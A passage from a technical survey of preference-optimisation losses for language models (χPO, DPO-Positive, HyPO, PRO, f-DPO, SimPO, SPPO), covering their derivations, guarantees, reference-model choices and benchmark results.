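The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, as log Z does in DPO. With φ(z) = z + log z, the loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β[φ(z_w) − φ(z_l)])

DPO uses log z in place of φ(z). Huang and colleagues also clip β times the difference in brackets to at most twice the reward range in either direction. They include the KL term because a pure chi-squared penalty can push some probabilities to exactly zero, where the formula for r fails. The logarithm prevents this. Any positive weight on the KL term up to that of the chi-squared term gives the same guarantee.

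Since log z is the log-ratio u, χPO adds z_w − z_l to the margin h. At z = 1 this doubles the effect of a small change in either log-ratio, so χPO begins like DPO with twice the β. The difference grows as a response gains probability. At β = 0.1, reaching a reward gap of 2 by raising only the chosen response's probability requires making that response 485 million times as likely under DPO, but 18 times as likely under χPO. If training lowers the rejected response's probability instead, the two losses require nearly the same fall in its log-probability.

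χPO also breaks the tie between policies P and Q from the section on DPO, which have the same margin although Q moved most of its probability to unlabelled responses. At β = 1 the χPO loss is 0.009 for P and 0.038 for Q. But Q can match P's loss by cutting the rejected response from 0.005 to about 0.001, so the preference for P is mild.

### The guarantee and its conditions

For any comparison policy with coverage C, the expected reward of the χPO policy falls short by at most an amount of order

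ε√C + βC + ε²/β

The first term is the error in judging the comparison policy. The second comes from the penalty, which makes the method too cautious when β is large. The third comes from over-optimisation. The learned policy's reward may be overstated by about ε times the square root of its own coefficient, but the objective also subtracts β times that coefficient, and the difference is at most ε²/(4β). The bound therefore does not depend on the coverage of other policies. With β = ε/√C, all three terms are of the same order, and the shortfall shrinks as √(C/n) for n pairs.

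The theorem assumes that both responses in each pair come from the reference model and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with bounded rewards. It also assumes that the policy class contains the optimum of the new objective and that the implicit rewards are bounded. The best β depends on C, which is unknown. The bound contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 22,000 for a reward range of 5, so the bound describes how the error scales but is not useful for predicting its size.

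The Bradley-Terry condition is essential. Without it, the goal is to find a policy that no other policy beats on average, and Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage isn't enough to guarantee finding one. They construct two sets of preferences, each with a winning policy whose worst-case ratio is at most 2, and show that every algorithm falls short by a fixed amount on one of the two sets, however many preference pairs it has. An iterative form of χPO based on self-play needs stronger coverage.

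An example from the paper shows the intended benefit. The reference model gives a safe response half the time, two rare responses 0.05 per cent of the time each, and a worthless fourth response otherwise. The safe response has a reward of 0.5. One rare response has a reward of 1 and the other 0. With 1,000 pairs, there is a 14 per cent chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The fit may then take the bad one for the good one, with these results:

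| Method | Safe response | Bad rare response | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| DPO, β = 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| χPO, β = 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.50 |

At β = 0.05, DPO gives almost no probability to the safe response, although the data support it. A larger β mostly fixes this, but Huang and colleagues construct a harder case in which no value of β works for DPO. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, object that the policy in this case changes its probabilities for responses it has no data on, which would not happen under gradient training if each response had its own score. Because language models share parameters between responses, the objection only weakens the example.

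### Tests of χPO

Huang and colleagues compared the two losses on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, three random seeds and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates in per cent against a fixed baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
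| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the standard setting in the first row, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. However, χPO tolerates a low β and long training, which badly degrade DPO. It also stayed at a much lower KL for the same β. Part of this follows from its doubled slope at the start, which acts like doubling β, so a comparison at equal KL would be fairer. Still, a factor of two in β is unlikely to explain a gap of 36 points or more.

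Rashidinejad and Tian prove that when the pairs do not come from the reference model, a single unlucky label can lead DPO, IPO and χPO to a poor policy. In one case, the data cover the best of three responses well but contain one comparison that a poor response happened to win. With a probability of at least 10 per cent, the trained policy then loses more than 0.15 in reward on a scale from 0 to 1. For χPO, they prove this when β is at most 1/3. In another case, the reference model is already the best policy, and one unlucky comparison causes training to make it worse.

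They also trained models with 8 billion parameters on two datasets. In one set-up, they used the datasets' existing responses. In the other, they started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, sampled several responses to each prompt, and paired the ones that a reward model scored highest and lowest. The table shows percentage win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) and, after the slash, on Arena-Hard.

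| Training pairs | Initial model | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, existing responses | 8.0 / 2.4 | 18.5 / 10.0 | 11.1 / 5.1 |
| UltraFeedback, existing responses | 4.8 / 2.0 | 22.5 / 13.3 | 13.2 / 8.9 |
| HelpSteer2, own samples | 33.4 / 23.0 | 40.9 / 29.6 | 42.1 / 35.8 |
| UltraFeedback, own samples | 33.4 / 23.0 | 44.2 / 38.4 | 44.3 / 34.7 |

χPO did far worse than DPO when the data were other models' responses, and about as well when they were the initial model's own samples. This fits the theory, although the two set-ups also started from different models. Penalising distance from the reference model is a sensible precaution only if that model produced the data. Otherwise, the penalty can keep the policy away from good responses that the data cover well.

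### Noisy and private labels

Log losses such as those in DPO and χPO have no upper limit, so one wrong label can have a large influence. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the log loss with the squared difference between the predicted preference probability and the label, which is 0 or 1. If the predicted probability of the recorded preference is 0.001, the log loss is 6.9, while the squared loss cannot exceed 1. With this change, the paper proves guarantees under single-policy coverage even when an adversary controls a fraction of the labels.

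The method also handles labels that annotators have randomised for privacy. Under randomised response with privacy parameter ε (unrelated to the reward error above), each annotator reports the true choice with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or 73 per cent at ε = 1. If labels are +1 and −1, randomising shrinks their average by a known factor, and multiplying every reported label by 2.16 corrects for this at ε = 1. Corruption does more damage after the randomising step than before it, because the correction then magnifies the false labels too.

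*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) addresses bad labels and length bias in one loss. Its error rate again depends on how well the data cover the optimal policy. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) derives its conservatism from calibrated uncertainty sets for reward differences rather than from a divergence.

Random label noise may not require a special loss if the only aim is to rank pairs. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse the whole family of losses from Tang and colleagues for one-token answers and a limited number of training steps. When preferred and rejected cases are well separated and the dataset is large, the error on new pairs stays near zero until the share of flipped labels approaches one half. With less separation, the same noise requires many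 more samples. In their tests with Llama-3.1-8B, how quickly accuracy fell also depended on the dataset. They measure the sign of the margin on new pairs from the same distribution, so the result does not extend to the quality of the model's generated text.

### Offline and online data

Another remedy for poor coverage is to label responses from the current policy, as self-play and other online methods do. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves that any purely offline method, whatever its loss, has a minimum error that depends on coverage. Online training can get below this minimum because the policy's samples come to resemble those of the best policy as it improves, which improves coverage.

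*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) experimentally tested explanations based on the data, the optimisation procedure, the loss and the size of the model, most of which failed. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the study used IPO for both kinds of training, and the online advantage persisted with other losses and larger models. Offline policies were better at classifying which of two responses people preferred, while online policies were better at producing good responses. An offline loss is trained and scored on classification, so one would expect this result if neither its regularisation nor its accuracy extends beyond the dataset. The study attributes the gap to sampling from the current policy, and adds that an offline algorithm with regularly refreshed data is in effect online.

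Iterative DPO's advantage over offline DPO may not come only from fresh responses, because it usually also uses a separate preference model to label them. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) reports controlled experiments in which this explicit preference model was a key factor in the advantage. The paper proposes an offline method that fits a preference model to the existing pairs, then trains the policy to match that model's predicted probabilities instead of the raw labels, which reduces the variance of training. This agrees with the earlier finding of Fisch and colleagues that fitting a policy to an explicit reward model protects it from misleading labels. A preference model fitted to fixed data can smooth out noise in the labels, but it has the same gaps in coverage as the data.

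## Loss terms and reference choices that limit drift

Offline losses limit a policy's drift only through the margins on labelled pairs. To limit drift more, a developer can add a term that depends on something else, such as the probability of the chosen response or a KL divergence measured on fresh samples. Alternatively, the developer can change the reference model, against which the loss measures every margin.

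### A likelihood term on chosen responses

The simplest addition is the loss of supervised fine-tuning, applied to the chosen response:

L = −log σ(βh) − α log π(y_w|x)

The new term penalises any fall in the chosen response's probability. It adds almost no computation, because DPO already computes that probability. Policies P and Q in the section on DPO have the same margin, but Q gives the chosen response a sixth of the probability that P does, so the new term makes Q's loss higher than P's by α log 6, or about 1.79α.

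Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive this term as a form of pessimism about responses that the data cover poorly. They set the policy against an adversary who chooses the reward. The policy seeks a high reward relative to a baseline policy, and the adversary seeks a reward that makes this advantage small but still fits the labels:

max over π, min over r: η · E[r(y) − r(y₀) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + L_BT(r)

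Here y comes from the policy, y₀ comes from the baseline, L_BT is the Bradley-Terry loss, and η sets the weight of the comparison between y and y₀ relative to that loss. If the data contain little about a response, the adversary can give it a low reward without fitting the labels any worse, so making that response more likely doesn't improve the policy's objective.

Under technical conditions on the set of possible rewards, the maximum and minimum can be swapped, so one can solve for the policy first, using the closed form from the first section. The bracket becomes β log Z − r(y₀), which equals −βu(y₀) because r = βu + β log Z. The objective is then the DPO loss plus −ηβ log π(y₀|x) and a constant. With the chosen responses as the baseline, the added term is the supervised term with α = ηβ. Liu and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall against any well-covered policy shrinks as 1/√n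 for n pairs.

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same term by penalising rewards under which the best policy would score highly. Its baseline can also be the reference model, which makes the term the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π). Using samples from the reference model as the baseline keeps the policy near that model, while using chosen responses pulls it towards the data, wherever the data came from.

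The two derivations do not fix the weight of the supervised term, and published values vary widely. At the start of training, DPO pushes up the chosen log-probability with a weight of β/2. Liu and colleagues used η = 0.005, which makes the supervised push one per cent as strong as DPO's. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) describe α = 1 with β = 0.1 as a common setting, which makes the supervised push 20 times as strong. The supervised weight also stays constant while DPO's shrinks, so the supervised term increasingly dominates.

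Liu and colleagues tested their small weight on two 7-billion-parameter models. The chosen responses kept a notably higher probability than under DPO, but the gains in quality were modest. GPT-4 picked the new model's responses over the DPO model's in 56 and 54 per cent of 150 comparisons, which is within sampling error of an even split. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from 21.2 to 23.3 per cent for one model and from 15.4 to 15.5 per cent for the other.

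The term also relies on the labels being correct. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that one unlucky comparison can make an already optimal reference model worse, and their proof also covers DPO with this term, whatever its weight. Their other result, in which a poor response wins by chance, does not cover this combination.

### DPO-Positive and other changes to the pairwise loss

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, leaves the chosen response alone until it falls below its reference probability:

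L = −log σ(βh − λβ · max(0, −u_w))

Below that point, the expression inside σ is β[(1 + λ)u_w − u_l], so the loss pushes the chosen response's log-probability up 1 + λ times as strongly as it pushes the rejected one's down. The extra computation is negligible. At β = 1 and λ = 1, policy P's loss stays at 0.05 and Q's rises to 0.15.

However, Q can cancel its penalty by lowering the rejected response's probability from 0.005 to about 0.0016. Cho and colleagues point out more generally that the loss still reaches its minimum when the rejected response has zero probability and the chosen one has any probability above zero. The supervised term doesn't have this problem because it is outside the σ.

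In practice, DPO-Positive restrained the policy better than this suggests. Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over one per cent of UltraFeedback, an extreme test of overfitting. DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses. Adding the supervised term pushed the probability of the chosen responses towards 1, but the KL from the reference model grew large both with DPO alone and with the added term. DPO-Positive slightly raised the probability of the chosen responses and kept the KL low.

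Bounded DPO replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture, λπ(y_l|x) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l|x). The mixture cannot fall below (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l|x), so reducing the rejected response's probability to zero lowers the loss by only a limited amount. If the loss on a single pair never rises above its starting value, the chosen response keeps at least 1 − λ of its reference probability, which is half at λ = 0.5.

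The table gives their scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO + supervised term (α) | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, and IFEval has only 541 prompts, so gaps of a point or two are weak evidence. The effect on probabilities is much clearer than the effect on scores.

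A newer method with a confusingly similar abbreviation, from *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026), instead pushes the policy away from the reference model's default answer, on the view that staying too close can also be a fault. It adds a penalty on the response that the reference model produces when it always picks its most probable next token. One version of the penalty is −(2/β_p) · log σ(−β_p · u_g), where u_g is that response's log-ratio and β_p sets how sharply the penalty changes with u_g.

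### A KL term on fresh samples

None of these terms measures the policy's distance from the reference model on the policy's own output. *The Importance of Online Data* shows how large that distance can be even when the implicit rewards are nearly right. Suppose the reference model produces only two responses, and DPO learns both of their rewards 0.1 too low. At β = 0.1, each response then has e⁻¹, or 37 per cent, of its optimal probability. The other 63 per cent goes to responses the reference model never produces, so the reverse KL is infinite. A real language model gives every response some probability, but if it gave those responses a total of one in a billion, the KL would still be at least 12 nats.

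The paper's remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), adds the missing penalty explicitly:

L = −log σ(βh) + λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

At each step, the policy generates new responses to the training prompts. The penalty's gradient weights the gradient of each response's log-probability by its log-ratio u, so minimising the penalty lowers the probability of responses that are more likely under the policy than under the reference model. The method needs no labels for the new responses and no reward model.

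| Model and test | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, summaries: win rate (%) | 42.2 | 46.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B, summaries: KL (nats) | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B, summaries: win rate (%) | 44.4 | 50.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B, summaries: KL (nats) | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | 28.4 | 30.7 |

In the summarisation tests, HyPO reached better win rates at a lower KL, averaged over three seeds. It also kept the KL lower when training continued for five passes through the data. But at a KL of 49 nats, the model is still far from the reference model, and PPO achieved higher win rates.

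HyPO has to generate text from the model during training. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, say that sampling from a language model is typically 10 to 100 times slower than training on existing text. HyPO therefore loses much of DPO's speed advantage, though the generated text doesn't need to be labelled.

### Restoring the regulariser that pairs leave out

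Guo and colleagues look for a cheaper solution inside the DPO loss itself. For one pair, simple algebra splits the loss into two parts:

−log σ(βh) = −βh/2 + log(2 cosh(βh/2))

The first part depends on the label and always favours a larger margin. Averaged over all pairs, it pushes each response up or down according to its average win rate minus one half. The second part is the regulariser, which is the same whichever response won and is lowest when the margin is zero.

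The regulariser needs no labels, so it can be computed on any pair of responses. If it covered every possible pair, it would reach its minimum only when the policy equals the reference model. DPO computes it only on labelled pairs, where it stays the same if the probabilities of both responses fall together. Guo and colleagues attribute likelihood displacement to this restriction.

Summing over all responses is impossible, so their method, proximalized preference optimisation (PRO), treats all the unlabelled responses as one "hyper response". Its probability is 1 minus the total for the labelled responses, whose probabilities DPO already computes. In its pairwise form, PRO amounts to DPO with an extra tie between each labelled response and the hyper response. At β = 1, the regulariser on the two ties totals 0.60 for policy P and 2.19 for Q, because Q moved so much probability to the unlabelled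 responses. A separate weight, also called α, sets the strength of the regulariser. Guo and colleagues prove that an optimum exists once this weight is large enough, and that the optimum fixes the probability of every labelled response.

The guarantee does not extend to individual unlabelled responses. Guo and colleagues consider this acceptable because the total probability of the bundle is fixed and most responses in it start out extremely unlikely. But the labelled responses to a real prompt are so improbable that the bundle holds nearly all the probability under both the policy and the reference model. Its log-ratio is therefore close to zero, and comparing a labelled response with it amounts to penalising that response's log-ratio. PRO thus prevents the two labelled responses from losing probability together, but the policy can still redistribute probability among almost all other responses.

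The experiments support the more limited benefit. When Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic's dialogue data, DPO's responses became much longer and its win rate fell, while response length and win rate stayed steady under PRO. On Mistral-7B, with each method at its best β, pairwise PRO scored 20.2 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 against DPO's 18.4, and 29.0 on IFEval against 19.2. DPO scored slightly higher on ARC, a set of science questions, with 61.8 against 61.3.

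Another test shows the value of giving the regulariser its own weight, α. PRO can also learn from single responses marked good or bad, and Guo and colleagues trained it on such data after discarding 99 per cent of the good responses. With the β that had worked best on the full dataset, the model produced repetitive nonsense and its win rate was 5.6 per cent. Raising β a hundredfold did not solve the problem, but raising α to 17.5 brought the win rate to 57.2 per cent, above the 53.4 per cent from the full dataset.

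### Other divergences in the DPO derivation

The KL divergence is one of a family. As Raheja and Pochhi define it, an f-divergence is the average of f(π/π_ref) over the reference model's responses, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. With z for the ratio π/π_ref, the derivation of χPO in the previous section carries over to other divergences and gives the loss

L = −log σ(β[f′(z_w) − f′(z_l)])

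Hu and colleagues describe this method, f-DPO, as DPO with the derivative f′ in place of the logarithm.

The derivation requires the optimal policy to give every response nonzero probability. This holds for every possible reward only if f′(z) tends to negative infinity as z approaches zero. Forward KL, reverse KL and the symmetric Jensen-Shannon divergence all satisfy this condition. The chi-squared divergence alone does not, so χPO adds a KL term.

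The next table shows what each choice requires to produce a reward gap of 2 at β = 0.1 if training changes the probability of only one of the two responses.

| Divergence | f′(z), without constants | Rejected response must fall to | Or chosen response must grow by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | log z | 0.000000002 of its reference probability | 485 million |
| Forward KL | −1/z | 0.048 | impossible |
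| Jensen-Shannon (doubled) | log(2z/(1 + z)) | 0.000000001 | impossible |
| Chi-squared | z | impossible | 21 |
| Chi-squared + KL (χPO) | z + log z | 0.000000006 | 18 |

With forward KL, the rejected response needs to lose only 95 per cent of its probability, far less than under DPO. But the push on each response is proportional to 1/z, so the response that has lost more probability gets the stronger push. This is usually the rejected one, so training still acts mainly by lowering its probability. χPO's push is proportional to 1 + z, so it pushes harder on the chosen response whenever that response has the higher ratio. The choice of divergence therefore affects how the loss treats the labelled responses, but all these losses, like DPO's, contain the unlabelled ones only indirectly.

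### The strength and identity of the reference

Most developers use the supervised model as the reference and choose a β that others have used. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested how much those two choices matter. They used DPO to train two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last column shows how often the trained Mistral policy gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one in validation pairs.

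| β | Mistral-7B win rate (%) | Tulu-2-7B win rate (%) | Pairs the Mistral policy ranks correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 | 43.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 49.5 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 51.3 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 | 54.4 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 60.5 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | output degenerated | 70.4 |

The best values of β were five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 used in earlier projects, but they were close to the point where quality collapsed. The policy's ranking of the pairs kept improving past that point. At low β, the probabilities of a few tokens changed drastically, especially that of the end-of-response token, which became much less likely, and the outputs grew longer. Constraining whole responses therefore did little to prevent extreme changes in single tokens.

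Liu, Liu and Cohan then replaced the reference with a stronger model. With Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which comes from the same base model, Mistral-7B's best score rose from 16.3 to 20.3. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which is stronger still, it was only 15.4. Tulu-2-7B, which is built on Llama 2, improved slightly with the Llama reference, from 10.5 to 11.2. With the Mistral reference, it ended below its starting score, and its output degenerated at every β of 0.1 or less. The researchers suggest that the reference must resemble the model being trained, though two models and two references are limited evidence for a general rule.

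In the two successful combinations, the best β was 1, at least 50 times higher than with the model's own reference. One likely reason is that the policy now partly learns from the reference. A margin of zero means the policy has the same odds between two responses as the reference, so a policy that starts from a different model must first learn those odds. Mistral-7B scored 20.3, almost the same as its reference at 20.6.

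### Updating the reference and adapting β

The reference can also change during training. TR-DPO, which Gorbatovski and colleagues introduced in 2024, periodically copies the current policy into the reference or blends the two. Liu, Liu and Cohan cite it as evidence that updating the reference improves DPO. Each full copy sets all margins back to zero, so every pair regains its initial weight of 0.5 and training can widen the margins again. The reference then limits drift within each stage but not the total drift from the original model. Even so, moving the KL reference raised the win rate in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments.

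A fixed β has a different weakness, because the same value applies to every prompt. Hu and colleagues consider a reference model that already matches human preferences on some prompts but is far from them on others. They prove that, under mild assumptions, no DPO-type loss can improve the policy on the second group without moving it away from the optimum on the first. The result also covers IPO and f-DPO. It suggests that regularisation should be stronger on prompts where the reference model is already good.

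Some methods adapt the training signal for each pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO*, the 2025 paper that criticised IPO's uniform target, first trains a reward model to estimate how much better each chosen response is, then uses that estimate to weight the pair's loss. This protects against overfitting on easy pairs, but depends on the reward model's accuracy. Rashidinejad and Tian instead adjust the labels during training so that the gradient fades for pairs that look untrustworthy. Combined with a new objective that gives less weight to poorly covered responses, this beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard. These are the largest gains across several set-ups, and they don't show how much the changing labels contribute on their own.

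### Training without a reference

Two popular methods from 2024 have no reference model. SimPO (simple preference optimisation) compares the average log-probability per token, with |y| for a response's length:

L = −log σ(β · log π(y_w|x)/|y_w| − β · log π(y_l|x)/|y_l| − γ)

The constant γ sets a target margin: the chosen response's average log-probability per token should exceed the rejected response's by at least γ/β nats. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response. This term compares the odds of the two responses, p/(1 − p), where p is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Both methods save memory and computation by not using a second model.

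Their success seems to contradict the idea that the reference keeps the policy in place. But the DPO loss shows how little the reference contributes there. Its margin is

h = [log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)] − [log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)]

The second bracket never changes, so the reference model supplies a fixed offset for each pair. This offset corrects for differences that existed before training, such as the lower log-probability of a longer response. SimPO replaces the length correction by averaging log-probabilities over tokens. Even without a reference in the loss, training starts from the fine-tuned model and takes a limited number of small steps, which also limits drift.

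Removing the reference model from the DPO loss without a substitute gives worse results. When Liu, Liu and Cohan used plain log-probabilities in the loss, Mistral-7B's best win rate was 12.8 per cent and its responses averaged 745 tokens, compared with 16.3 per cent and 359 tokens with the reference. They prove that the plain version corresponds to reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied output. This bonus acts as a regulariser, but it does not favour the original model.

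The same experiments weaken the case that reference-free methods are better. In a comparable setting, ORPO scored 14.7 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, while Zephyr, an earlier DPO model with β = 0.1, scored 13.4 per cent. DPO with β = 0.01 beat both, so part of ORPO's reported lead came from a poorly tuned baseline.

Keeping the reference model in the loss does not reliably protect other abilities either. In Rashidinejad and Tian's experiments, GSM8K scores dropped sharply in some set-ups under DPO, which keeps the reference, as well as under SimPO.

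## The SPPO loss and training by self-play

Most of the losses covered so far assume that a hidden reward explains annotators' choices, but no reward fits preferences that form a cycle. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward with a game between two policies, in which a policy wins when annotators prefer its response. The paper's method, self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), trains a policy over several rounds on new responses that the policy generates in each round.

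### How cycles arise

A group can have cyclic preferences even if every member is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No reward can match all three majorities, because A would have to score higher than A.

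Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if there are no ties, a reward function can agree with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. The reward function only has to give the majority's favourite in each pair the higher reward, so the result covers every kind of reward model, including Bradley-Terry. They also prove that if annotators draw their rankings at random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. A single cyclic triple is enough for this theorem, so it does not show that cycles are common. With three responses, about 6 per cent of the possible mixes of rankings produce a cycle.

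A single judge can also produce cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a language model may switch between several consistent orderings, so that pooling its answers creates a cycle that no single ordering contains. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested judges on triples of models answering the same AlpacaEval instruction. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4 to 8 per cent of instructions and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21 to 23 per cent, partly because of a bias towards responses in a particular position. GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the three models were about equally good, as in self-play, where all the responses come from one policy. But averaging GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions produced no cycles among 20 models.

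### A game in place of a reward

Write P(π beats π') for the chance that a response from policy π beats one from policy π'. The game is to find the policy with the best result against its strongest opponent:

max over π, min over π': P(π beats π')

Both players have the same options, so neither can guarantee more than one half. A policy that guarantees one half is a Nash equilibrium, because no other policy beats it more than half the time. In the cycle above, that policy gives probability one third to each of A, B and C.

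An uneven cycle shows how the equilibrium differs from a ranking by average win rate. Each row gives the probability that one response beats the others, with a tie against itself:

| | A | B | C | Average win rate | Equilibrium probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

A has the highest average win rate because it beats B so easily, and IPO would favour A if the data contained all three responses equally often. But a policy that always gave A would lose to C 60 per cent of the time. In the equilibrium mixture, B is rare, so beating it adds little to A's win rate, and all three responses win half their comparisons against the mixture.

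Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when that response beats every other by a majority. In the IPO section's four-response example, D beats every other response this way, so it is the equilibrium, whereas IPO's choice depended on how often each response appeared in the data. If no response beats all the others, the equilibrium mixes at least three. RLHF with a vanishing KL penalty would tend to settle on one response, so the researchers see the game as a way to preserve minority preferences.

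The game has no reference model or KL penalty, and its equilibria do not depend on the model that training starts from. Any restraint on drift must therefore come from the method used to solve the game.

### From the multiplicative update to a squared error

Wu and colleagues start from a classic algorithm for such games, which Freund and Schapire analysed in 1999. Write π_t for the policy at the start of round t, and p_t(y) for the probability that response y beats a random response from π_t. The next policy is

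π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) · exp(η · p_t(y)) / Z_t(x)

where Z_t(x) again makes the probabilities add up to one. This is IPO's optimum when the current policy serves as both the reference and the opponent, with τ = 1/η. A larger step size η therefore means weaker regularisation.

Let u now be the log-ratio between the new policy and π_t. Taking logarithms gives one equation for each response:

u(y) = η · p_t(y) − log Z_t(x)

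DPO and IPO subtract the equations for two responses to cancel log Z. SPPO instead keeps a separate equation for each response and minimises its squared error over samples from π_t. One could estimate log Z from further samples, but Wu and colleagues replace it with η/2, which gives the SPPO loss:

L = (u(y) − η(p_t(y) − ½))²

A response that wins half its comparisons should keep its probability, a better one should gain and a worse one should lose.

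Replacing log Z with η/2 is accurate only under some conditions. A policy's average win rate against itself is one half, so log Z is at least η/2 by Jensen's inequality. Wu and colleagues work out two extreme cases for a large number of responses. If a coin flip decides each preference, all win rates approach one half and log Z approaches η/2. If the responses have a strict ranking, win rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 and log Z is log((e^η − 1)/η). This is 0.54η at η = 1 but 0.993η at η = 1,000, the η they used in their experiments. They chose η/2 because irregular preferences partly motivated the method.

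"Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment" also argues that the constant need not be exact because it acts as a baseline, which in policy-gradient methods reduces noise without changing the average update. The average update is unchanged at the first step on unselected samples from π_t, because the average gradient of log π is zero there. This no longer holds once the policy moves away from π_t, or if training uses only the best and worst samples.

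In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the same loss without approximating log Z. They look for a reward r that separates winning from losing responses, with a penalty on the size of r. If a response's win rate is w, r maximises wr − (1 − w)r − (c/2)r², so r = (2w − 1)/c. Setting c = 2 and r = u/η gives SPPO's target, η(w − ½). This explains the ½, but a policy may still be unable to reach all the targets, because its probabilities must add up to one.

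### The algorithm and its guarantee

In each round, the current policy generates K responses to each prompt, and a preference model estimates the probability that each response beats each of the others. A response's estimated win rate is the average of these probabilities over all K responses, with the comparison against itself counted as a tie. Training then minimises the SPPO loss on some or all of these responses, and the resulting policy generates the data for the next round.

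Theorem 4.1 of the paper concerns the average of the policies from T rounds, which one could run by picking one of the T models at random for each response. Its advantage over earlier arguments for self-play is that it needs no assumption about rewards or cycles. The proof leads to a bound for every opposing policy π:

P(π beats the average policy) ≤ ½ + η/4 + KL(π ‖ π₁)/(ηT)

The η/4 term grows with the step size, and the last term depends on the distance from the starting policy π₁ to the opponent. If η shrinks as 1/√T, both terms shrink at that rate. According to Li, Zhang and colleagues, a later method, ONPO, improves the rate to 1/T by predicting the next round's win rates.

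For realistic distances, the guarantee is useful only after many rounds. Suppose the opponent always gives the same 200-token response, and the starting policy gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.8. The KL is then 45 nats. Even with the best η, it takes about 18,000 rounds for the bound to limit the opponent's advantage to five percentage points. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds in their experiments, after which the bound is still above 1 and so doesn't limit the advantage at all.

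The theorem also assumes realisability, meaning that the model can represent each round's target and training reaches it exactly. The theorem uses the true log Z rather than the approximation η/2. Its guarantee applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, whereas developers normally use the last policy.

This last difference can matter when preferences are cyclic. Suppose an equilibrium π_eq gives every response nonzero probability, as in both cycles above. Every policy then wins exactly half its comparisons against π_eq, and one exact update changes KL(π_eq ‖ π_t) by log Z_t − η/2. This change is never negative, so by this measure the policy never gets closer to the equilibrium and usually moves away. It circles instead. If A becomes common, C gains because it beats A, and then B gains because it beats C. Averaging the policies over rounds cancels this movement. When one response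 beats all the others, the last policy can converge to it.

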